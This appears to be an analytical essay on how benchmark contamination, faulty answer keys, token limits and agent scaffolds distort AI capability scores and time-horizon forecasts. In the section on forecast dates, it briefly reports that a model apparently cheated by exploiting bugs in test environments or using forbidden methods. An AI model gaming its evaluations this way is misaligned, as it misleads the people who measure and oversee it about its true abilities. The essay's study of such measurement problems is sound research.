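Suppose the earlier model scored 60% on the old test but only 56% on the twin. It can't have memorized the old test, so the twin must be slightly harder. The simplest correction subtracts those 4 points from the raw gap, leaving 6 points of inflation, a fifth of the gain. But on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, the same difference in difficulty lowers scores less near the top. A difference that lowers a score from 60% to 56% would lower a score of about 82.5% to 80%. That makes $d$ 2.5 points and the inflation 7.5, a quarter of the gain. If the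 twin is easier than the original, as GSM1k may be, $d$ is negative and the raw gap understates the inflation.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. A 10-point gap between scores on GSM8K's test set and GSM1k has a margin of error of about 3 points. If each test had only 100 questions, the margin would be about 10 points, as large as the gap.

The example also relies on the earlier score not being inflated. If that 60% had also been inflated by 10 points, both scores would be too high, but the 30-point gain would be real.

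### Altered versions of the same questions

Changing the names and numbers in existing questions takes much less work than writing new ones, and a model that has only memorized the original text will fail the changed questions. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately contaminated failed in this way. With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether it has memorized anything, and the method works only if the changes don't make the questions easier or harder.

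GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), shows how hard that is to ensure. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. Accuracy fell across 25 models, which they took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all open-weight, and found much less of a decline.

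One reason is that the 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, and a model that fails one variant of a question is likely to fail others. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers. After they controlled for this too, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8 models.

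The drop also depended on the prompt. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, and the researchers tried four other ways of writing the solutions. Two of these had the model write a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four formats. Memorization doesn't easily explain a drop that goes away when the examples are rewritten. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

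Altered questions can also make a contaminated model look clean, because soft contamination would prepare it for the altered version as well as the original. Zhang and colleagues add that changing the numbers in an old problem covers only a tiny part of the range of problems a test is meant to sample. A model that has memorized the solution steps for one question can reuse them on all 50 of its variants.

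### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question first published after its training data ended. Annual exams therefore allow a natural comparison between scores on papers from before and after that date, if the examiners keep the difficulty steady from year to year.

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) applies this to newer models, using questions from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2019 to 2024 exams. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower, while open models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher. The paper concludes that any overlap between the older exams and the training data had only a modest effect.

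Even that may be too much to read into the result. The 2025 set has 190 items, so a model scoring 80% has a margin of error of almost 6 points. The three frontier models all answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set could explain all three drops. The open models' scores held steady, which is some evidence that the 2025 set was no harder. But those models score 28 to 37 points below the frontier models, and they would have lost little if the examiners had made only the hardest questions harder.

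Scores can also be compared across benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether scores on one benchmark shift relative to scores on another after release.

### Completing a question from a fragment

Researchers can also test for memorization directly by showing the model part of a test item and checking whether it can supply the rest. An exact match on text that nobody could guess is strong evidence that the item was in the training data. OpenAI found this kind of evidence when it got models from three companies to reproduce SWE-bench fixes.

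Recall of test material is much weaker evidence of how much a score is inflated. Haimes and colleagues compared their TruthfulQA gaps with an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, who had hidden one wrong option in each question and asked models to reproduce it. Of the three models compared, Mistral 7B reproduced the most options (15%) but had the smallest gap, at 8.5 points, while GPT-3.5 reproduced the fewest (10%) and had the largest gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that more recall means more inflation.

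Zhang and colleagues compared more models. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, on the assumption that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have a larger gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, but the relationship was loose. The highest and lowest probabilities came from two versions of the same Mixtral model, which had similar gaps. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers, who had published the training data, reported finding a few GSM8K problems in it, yet these models had almost no gap. Evidently, training on a few test questions doesn't always raise a model's score.

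A failed probe doesn't clear a model either, since the model may have learned an answer without learning to recite the question.

### Contaminating a model on purpose

The surest way to learn the clean score is to train the same model with and without the benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, using worked solutions to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason at length. They trained one version on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question from six mathematics and science benchmarks, each with a solution written by a stronger model. The clean version averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks and the contaminated one 53.3%, a gain of 10.8 points.

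The gain varied widely between benchmarks. It was zero on AMC 2023, a high-school competition where the clean version already scored 77.5%, and 18 points on AIME 2025, a harder competition where the clean version scored 21.7%. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each one counts for more than 3 points. Test questions made up 27% of the contaminated version's training examples, far more than an accidental leak would supply. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary training raised the average more than the leaked questions did.

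In the main experiment, the researchers leaked only half of the questions from each benchmark, which raised the average score by 8.8 points. They used the other half to test ten methods for detecting contamination. Most of these methods assume that a model is more confident when it answers a question it has trained on. The simplest, called Loss, takes the model's answer $o$ to a question $q$ and averages the log-probability of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

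$$\phi(q,o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i} \log \pi(o_i \mid q, o_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question and the answer so far. A higher average suggests that the model was trained on the question. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a random leaked question above a random unleaked one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
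|---|---|---|
| LiRA: confidence relative to a similar model | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| Loss: average confidence | 75.5 | 61.3 |
| Min-K%: confidence in the least probable tokens | 75.0 | 61.3 |
| Max-K%: confidence in the most probable tokens | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| Verbatim: completing the last fifth of the question | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The completion probe failed from the start, even though the model had trained on the questions three times per pass through the data. The model was trained to produce the solution when given the question, so the training did little to teach it the question's wording.

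After 64 steps of reinforcement learning on clean problems, the other detectors were much worse at telling leaked questions from unleaked ones. After 156 steps, those that use only the model's confidence were close to chance. The model became more confident on both groups, but its confidence rose more on the unleaked questions, where it had more room to rise, until it was similar on both.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of an attempt at a problem. Clipping mainly restrains unusual successes, which are more common on unleaked questions. The model then learns mainly from typical successes, and its confidence on unleaked questions catches up with its confidence on leaked ones. Their experiments support this explanation, since the Loss detector's result fell by only 2 points without clipping, compared with 14 points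 with it. Extra ordinary training on clean worked solutions also did not hide the contamination.

The leaked answers still raised the model's score after reinforcement learning. Its average was about 5 points above that of a clean model that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and 7.1 points above that of a clean model that had not.

Detection was even harder when the researchers took models that could already reason and trained them on half of the benchmark questions as a last step. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but even LiRA reached only 59%. The models' confidence rose about as much on the unleaked half, which suggests that they had learned something about this type of question as well as the particular answers. Detectors did better on general-knowledge questions, where long reasoning matters less. For leaked questions from the non-scientific part of MMLU-Pro, the Loss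 detector fell only from 94% to 89% after reinforcement learning.

Current frontier models go through far more reinforcement learning than 156 steps, and many companies don't give outsiders the token probabilities that most detectors need. So a detector's failure to find contamination in such a model is poor evidence that its mathematics or coding scores aren't inflated.

### How large the inflation is

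Where these methods find inflation, it is mostly between 5 and 15 points. Small open models that trained on the test, accidentally or deliberately, tend to be in that range. For frontier models, the estimates range from about zero on school arithmetic to 11 points for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA. The estimate for GPT-5 on the engineering exam is 5 points, but it is uncertain. None of these estimates suggests that most of a leading model's score comes from memorized answers.

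The GSM1k and TruthfulQA results seem to conflict over GPT-4, but they fit together if memory helps only with questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model can answer a share $a$ of the questions unaided and has memorized a share $m$, and that the two are unrelated. Its inflation is then

$$m\,(1-a)$$

A model that has memorized half of a test gains 20 points if it could have answered 60% of the questions anyway, but only 2.5 points if it could have answered 95%. The leading models of 2024 could solve nearly all of GSM8K, so memorization could add little to their scores. Memorization can raise TruthfulQA scores more, because the benchmark tests facts, which a model can't work out if it doesn't already know them.

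Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for the frontier models' small gaps. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for its largest model alone. It is more likely that Mistral Large could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. The small gaps on GSM1k therefore don't show that inflation would also be small on a harder public test, where a frontier model still fails many questions and memorized answers could add much more to its score.

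## Errors that make scores too low

Some errors make a model look less capable than it is. The answer key may be wrong, the model may run out of its computing budget, or the software around it may limit what it can do. A forecaster who corrects only for memorization and shortcuts can end up with a less accurate estimate than the original score. The discount should equal the points gained from memorization and shortcuts minus the points lost to these errors. If the losses grow with newer models, they also flatten the measured trend and make transformative AI look further off.

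### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, divided into Tiers 1 to 3 and a research-level Tier 4. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. But its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

Bogaart and colleagues report that scores rose across the board after the correction, though the ranking of models stayed similar. The gain could be much larger for a stronger model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 13% on the original Tier 4 for GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* page lists 20% on the corrected version. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the original, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest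 problems* reports about 75% on the corrected version. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 22 points to about 55.

The corrections can't explain quite all of GPT-5.5's rise. Its first score corresponds to solving 17 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, of which 41 remained after the update. If the model had solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 71%. The rest of the rise must come from chance or from differences between OpenAI's test and Epoch AI's.

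A model loses a point to a wrong answer key only if it would have solved the problem. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and a model can solve a share $a$ of the problems, its score falls by about $e \times a$. GPT-5 Pro could solve few Tier 4 problems, so wrong keys could lower its score only a little. The same pattern appeared on a small scale in January 2026, when Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the repairs raised the scores of only GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2. This error is therefore larger for newer models, which makes the trend in scores look flatter than it is.

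Strict graders also lower scores. CORE-Bench asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The benchmark's makers ran each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results to decide how far an answer could differ from theirs. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had more than one valid reading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that regrading eight tasks and removing a ninth raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored around 20%. The faults became obvious only once agents could find correct solutions that the makers had not expected.

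### Ceilings

Wrong answer keys and impossible tests also cap honest scores. In the six months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 tasks with serious faults are impossible without inside knowledge of the fix, the highest honest score is about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve.

Errors in a benchmark can create a ceiling on scores that looks like a set of very hard problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once across all 32, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. It then failed all 100 further attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. Across all of Epoch AI's runs, some model had solved 57% of the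 problems at least once. Epoch AI guessed that this figure would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach.

Wrong answer keys probably account for a much larger share of the problems models hadn't solved than Epoch AI allowed. The 2026 audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which left 57% sound. Models had already solved the same share by October 2025, so either they had solved nearly every sound problem or their answers matched the key on some of the faulty ones.

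Even a benchmark without errors can't measure progress beyond 100%, and the best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%. A capability index reduces this problem by adding harder benchmarks, but the S-curve used by Ho and colleagues assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. If errors cap a benchmark at 84%, the index can understate real progress over the last few points before that cap.

### When wrong keys and contamination cancel

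Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model can work out the correct answers to 600, so its true score is 60%. The key is wrong on about 30 of those 600, so the model gets credit for only 570. It has also memorized part of the published key, mistakes included, which gets it credit for 50 more questions and raises its score to 62%. Contamination added 5 percentage points and errors in the key removed 3, so the score is only 2 points too high. A forecaster who subtracted all 5 would get 57%, which is too low.

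Without memorization the model would have missed 430 points, so to gain 50 it must have memorized about 12% of the key. For a model with ability $a$ that has memorized a share $m$ of a key with error rate $e$,

$$\text{net error} = m\,\big[1 - a(1-e)\big] - e\,a$$

The table keeps the memorized share and the error rate the same and raises only the model's ability.

| True ability (%) | Lost to wrong keys (points) | Gained from memory (points) | Score (%) | Net error (points) |
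|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 62.0 | +2.0 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 78.8 | −1.2 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 87.2 | −2.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 95.6 | −4.4 |

The two errors cancel out when ability is about 72%. Above that, the score is too low even though the model is contaminated. Between the first and third rows, ability rises by 30 points but the score rises by only 25, so the trend in scores understates the improvement.

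The result depends on how much newer models memorize. A model with 90% ability would need to have memorized about 34% of the key to gain 5 points from memory, and its score would then be half a point too high. The example also assumes that a memorized answer matches the key even where the key is wrong. OpenAI found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where memorized fixes helped models pass faulty tests. Repairing such tests also removes some of the inflation from memorization.

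### Budgets, failed runs and refusals

Models that reason at length can run out of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI first limited each FrontierMath attempt to 100,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and exceeded it on 3% of the problems. With a limit of 1 million tokens, it never ran out and scored 29%, though chance could explain part of the difference between two single runs. Epoch AI adopted the higher limit in November 2025 because models were exceeding the old one more and more often. A fixed limit therefore tends to flatten the trend in scores until the tester raises the limit. The resulting rise in scores can look like a jump in ability, particularly if the tester reruns only the newer models, as Epoch AI did.

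Technical failures also tend to affect new models, because testers want results soon after release, when a developer's servers may be unreliable. Epoch AI retried failed requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro at least ten times before counting a problem as wrong, which happened on 7% of problems. The model scored only 10%, so the failures probably lowered its score by less than a point. A later rerun had no such failures. Errors like this add noise to the newest scores but have no lasting effect on the slope.

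A refusal usually earns no points. This matters most in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The loss could grow as safeguards tighten or shrink as models get better at recognizing harmless questions, so there is no general reason to expect it to bias the trend in one direction.

### Models the public can't use

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a trend based on public models is somewhat out of date. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes METR's estimates for February and March 2026. The best public models had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and METR judged that the best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every four to five months, a 16-hour horizon puts internal models about two months ahead. At 80% reliability, the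 estimates were 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones, which puts internal models four to seven months ahead.

If companies always wait the same length of time before releasing a model, the public trend line shifts later but keeps its slope. The slope becomes too shallow only if the delay grows. Milestones inside a company, such as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, depend on the internal model, so their forecast dates should move earlier by the length of the delay.

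### The dispute over agent software

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps. On CORE-Bench, the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, hid a newer model's progress. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with it, below the 51% of the older Opus 4.1. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.5 scored 78% even before the regrading, while Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower than it had with CORE-Agent. Comparing each model's better result puts the newer model 27 points ahead rather than 9 behind. The benchmark's makers aren't sure why the scaffold made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones.

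In April 2026, critics similarly argued that METR had understated the time horizons of the best systems since May 2025, because it ran models in its own scaffolds instead of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. METR staff replied that they had tested both, and the critics corrected their post.

In the latest of these tests, METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR usually uses ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, while Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. To judge the role of chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is a tie. Codex beat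 Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been worse.

Jurkovic also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the estimate barely changed. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the commercial tools, which companies design for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though no user was there to accept. METR's comparison also left out the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex, but Jurkovic doubts that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would equal four or five months of progress on the trend.

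For these two models, the evidence is against the critics. The CORE-Bench result doesn't contradict that evidence, since CORE-Agent may suit Opus 4.5 worse than ReAct does. But software that suits one generation of models can hold back the next, so METR's result may not apply to newer models or much longer tasks.

### Large tasks that are easy to check

A measured horizon can also be too low for some kinds of work because the test includes other kinds. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers software engineering tasks whose results an AI can check easily and cheaply, and which need only ideas already on the internet. Writing a replacement for an existing program is often such a task. The AI makes mistakes, but it can write tests to find them and keep fixing the program.

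Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but later raised the estimate to about 20 times and considers well over 100 times plausible. Multiplying METR's 12 hours by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, and multiplying by 100 gives about seven months. Greenblatt's own estimate for public models on 1 March 2026 ranged from a month to several years, assuming that the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost. The horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter.

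These figures are a judgement based on a few demonstrations. Greenblatt gave an AI system two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the system needed an hour or two of written guidance at the start and some reminders later. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check the results. Claude also wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt reports that some of the large tasks had no solutions online to copy, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for those. But nobody drew a representative sample of such tasks or timed people on them, as METR does for many of its own, so a factor of 20 could easily be several times too high or too low.

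Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds would help moderately on METR's tasks, but most of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work. METR's remaining unsolved tasks are harder to check and to improve step by step, and models fail them because of real limits. The gap also seems to be widening. Greenblatt believes the horizon on easily checked tasks is growing faster than exponentially, and if so, METR's trend is too flat for those tasks. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

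Not every horizon should be multiplied by 20. Greenblatt estimates that on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half or a third of METR's figure. Little of today's AI research consists purely of easily checked tasks, because experiments can be expensive and choosing and interpreting them takes judgement. The size of the correction to a forecast depends on how much of the work needed to reach the milestone an AI can check for itself.

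## Constant and growing inflation, and how each moves a forecast date

If a model's score is 10 points too high, the effect on a forecast date depends on whether older models' scores were too high as well, because the forecast extrapolates a trend across many models. Constant inflation is the same size for old and new models on the scale being extrapolated, so it raises the trend line without changing its slope. Growing inflation is larger for newer models, so it makes the line steeper than real progress would.

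### The wait until a target

METR's time horizon is the simplest scale for working out the difference, because its trend is close to exponential. Let $H$ be the measured horizon of today's best model and $k$ the factor by which it is too long, so that the true horizon is $H/k$. If the milestone needs a true horizon of $H^*$, the number of doublings left is

$$\log_2\frac{H^*}{H/k} = \log_2\frac{k\,H^*}{H}$$

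The measured horizon doubles every $D$ months, but a share $f$ of that growth, counted in doublings, is inflation. In $D$ months the true horizon completes only $1-f$ of a doubling, so a full one takes $D/(1-f)$ months. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{wait} = \frac{D\,\log_2(k\,H^*/H)}{1-f}$$

Suppose the measured horizon is 40 hours, the doubling time is 3.6 months and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The target is arbitrary, but the horizon and doubling time are recent figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

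| Assumed inflation | Doublings left | Months per true doubling | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 3.6 | 20.3 |
| $k$ = 4 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 27.5 |
| $k$ = 10 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 32.3 |
| $f$ = 0.25 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 27.1 |
| $f$ = 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| $k$ = 4 and $f$ = 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 55.0 |

Constant inflation delays the forecast date by the same number of months however distant the target is. A factor of 4 is two doublings, which adds 7.2 months. Growing inflation lengthens the wait proportionally, so it delays distant targets more. With $f$ at 0.5, a target of 200 hours moves back by 8 months and a target of 2,000 hours by 20 months.

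Constant inflation also moves a forecast date less when progress is fast. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, correcting for inflation by a factor of 4 would delay the forecast date by 14 months, twice as long as at the current pace.

Even a serious error in one model's horizon therefore tends to move the forecast date by only months. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the whole drop were inflation, $k$ would be 1.7 and the delay would be less than three months. But the drop may well have another cause, since Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%.

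The largest documented discrepancy comes from cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considers none of these figures robust. A forecaster who used 270 hours when the true horizon was 11.3 would overestimate the horizon by a factor of $k \approx 24$ and predict a date more than 16 months too early. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the cheating it detects doesn't inflate the trend.

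### When the target contains the same inflation

Suppose $k$ is 4, so that the best model's measured horizon of 40 hours is a true horizon of 10 hours. A forecaster judges from what this model can do that the milestone needs a horizon 50 times longer, and sets a target of 2,000 measured hours. The true target is then 500 hours, which is still 50 times the true horizon, so the factor cancels and the wait is still 20 months. Discounting the horizon but not the target would wrongly add 7 months.

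The factor doesn't cancel if the target comes from outside the benchmark. A forecaster might choose 2,000 hours because relevant human projects take that long. That figure contains no benchmark inflation, so the forecaster needs to correct today's horizon for it.

Growing inflation doesn't cancel in either case. If half of the measured growth is inflation and this continues, the measured horizon will reach 2,000 hours on schedule after 20 months, but the true horizon will have grown only 7-fold instead of 50-fold. The table rows with $f$ alone describe this situation, with a target set relative to current models. If inflation stopped growing tomorrow, the measured trend would slow to match the true one, but the milestone would arrive no sooner because it depends on true ability. The date depends on how much of the past growth used to estimate $D$ was inflation.

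The target horizon is very uncertain. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that it is unclear which horizon would count as human level, and that forecasters choose widely different ones. In the formula, a target ten times higher has the same effect as a $k$ of 10. With no inflation, the wait from a 40-hour horizon is about 7 months for a target of one working month and 32 months for a target of ten working years.

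### What growing inflation implies about today's models

The two kinds of inflation are linked. If inflation has supplied a share $f$ of growth over the last $n$ measured doublings, and there was none before, then today

$$k = 2^{fn}$$

A large discount on the slope implies a testable claim about what current models can do.

The full trend starts with GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). From 2 seconds to 40 hours is a factor of 72,000, or about 16 doublings. If half of those doublings had been inflation throughout the trend, the true horizon would have doubled eight times, to about 9 minutes. The table shows what other combinations imply for the same target of 2,000 true hours.

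| $f$ | Measured doublings since inflation began | $k$ today | True horizon today | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 20 hours | 32 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 10 hours | 37 |
| 0.25 | 16 (since GPT-2) | 16 | 2.4 hours | 46 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 10 hours | 55 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 2.5 hours | 69 |
| 0.5 | 16 (since GPT-2) | 270 | 9 minutes | 99 |

The last row is very hard to believe. The same discount would give Opus 4.6 a true horizon of 5 minutes, yet METR measured 7 hours on tasks whose text and solutions it kept private. Training on similar tasks could also have helped the model with the private ones, but it would have had to lengthen the measured horizon by a factor of almost 90. In the Redwood Research demonstrations, an AI system also completed what looked like months of useful programming. Even a share of 0.25 since GPT-2 would put Opus 4.6 at only about an hour.

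A large $f$ is more plausible if it began recently. Ziegler and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at around 50 minutes. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 5.6 doublings. If half of that growth was inflation, today's true horizon is about 6 hours and $k$ is about 7. A six-hour horizon is not absurd, and it is roughly what a sceptic would expect if they think that ability still doubles every seven months and that the recent speed-up is an artefact. Inflation would explain the whole drop in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 if $f$ were 0.49.

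Fresh tasks could distinguish these possibilities. METR models the chance that an AI with horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A $\beta$ of about 0.67 matches the estimates for early 2026, when the best public models had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. With that value, a model with a true horizon of 40 hours should complete 75% of new eight-hour tasks. One with a 6-hour horizon should complete about 45%, and one with a 9-minute horizon about 7%. The test would need tasks unlike anything in the training data and enough people to time them properly, which is expensive, but it wouldn't take hundreds of tasks to tell 75% from 45%.

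Errors in the human completion times can distort the trend in the same way as inflation, but the length of the record limits the distortion. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope is similar either way. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR had overstated the longest tasks by a factor of 2 relative to the shortest, only one of the 13 would be false.

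ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the forecast date by about four months. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and change the slope.

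The protection is weaker for the recent trend because it covers fewer doublings. METR's March correction of a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. A 20% cut is about 2% of the growth when spread over 16 doublings, but would be 8% over the last four. METR's Tom Cunningham has also warned that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so an error in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

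### Constant in points is not constant in the trend

Researchers usually report inflation in percentage points. Forecasters extrapolate log-odds, or something built on them. The log-odds of a score $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Ten extra points add 0.4 on this scale when they raise a score from 50% to 60%, but 1.2 when they raise it from 85% to 95%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 in the Rosetta Stone index, and at 0.55 units of progress a year, the smaller gain equals about nine months of progress and the larger one more than two years. A model's place on the index also depends on its other scores, however.

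Suppose an old model's true score is 50% and a new model's is 85%, and both measured scores are 10 points too high. The inflation is constant in points, so the measured gain of 35 points is correct. In log-odds, however, the true gain is 1.7 and the measured gain is 2.5, so $f$ is about 0.3. A forecaster who assumed that equal inflation in points cancels would make no correction, even though almost a third of the measured log-odds slope is inflation.

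METR's horizon works similarly. If inflation adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds of success on tasks of every length, the formula for $p$ gives

$$k = e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Inflation multiplies the horizon by a constant factor only if $\Delta$, measured in log-odds, and $\beta$ both stay constant. When $\beta$ is 0.67, raising $\Delta$ by 0.4 multiplies the horizon by 1.8, and raising it by 1.2 multiplies the horizon by 6.

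The horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises almost as evenly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

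On their scale, a small unfair advantage could have moved a model across most of the flat stretch and multiplied its horizon several times. It would do much less for a model with a 10-hour horizon. Constant inflation in ability can therefore look like a sudden jump followed by growth that is slightly too slow. The 9-minute figure is also imprecise, because it lies in the flat stretch and is hard to distinguish from 2 minutes or 30. Current horizons are well past that stretch, so recent doublings are more comparable with each other, though nobody knows whether the scale stays even out to 2,000 hours.

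### A stable ranking can hide a distorted slope

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination is largely uniform across these models. They also added models deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions to the GSM8K ranking. Two of these fell 10 and 17 places on the reworded questions, so the method can detect large differences between models.

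This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but it helps a forecaster much less, because growing inflation can exaggerate progress without changing the models' ranking. For example, three successive models with true abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in log-odds and inflation of 0, 0.5 and 1 would score 0, 1.5 and 3. The ranking is correct, but inflation accounts for a third of the measured growth.

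The comparison is also limited mostly to open models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period. Xiao and Cheng measure each model against Llama 2, so they can't detect inflation that Llama 2 shares. Rewording the questions also fails to expose models trained on reworded copies. They confirmed this by training some models that way, but detected those models with a second comparison that used newly generated questions.

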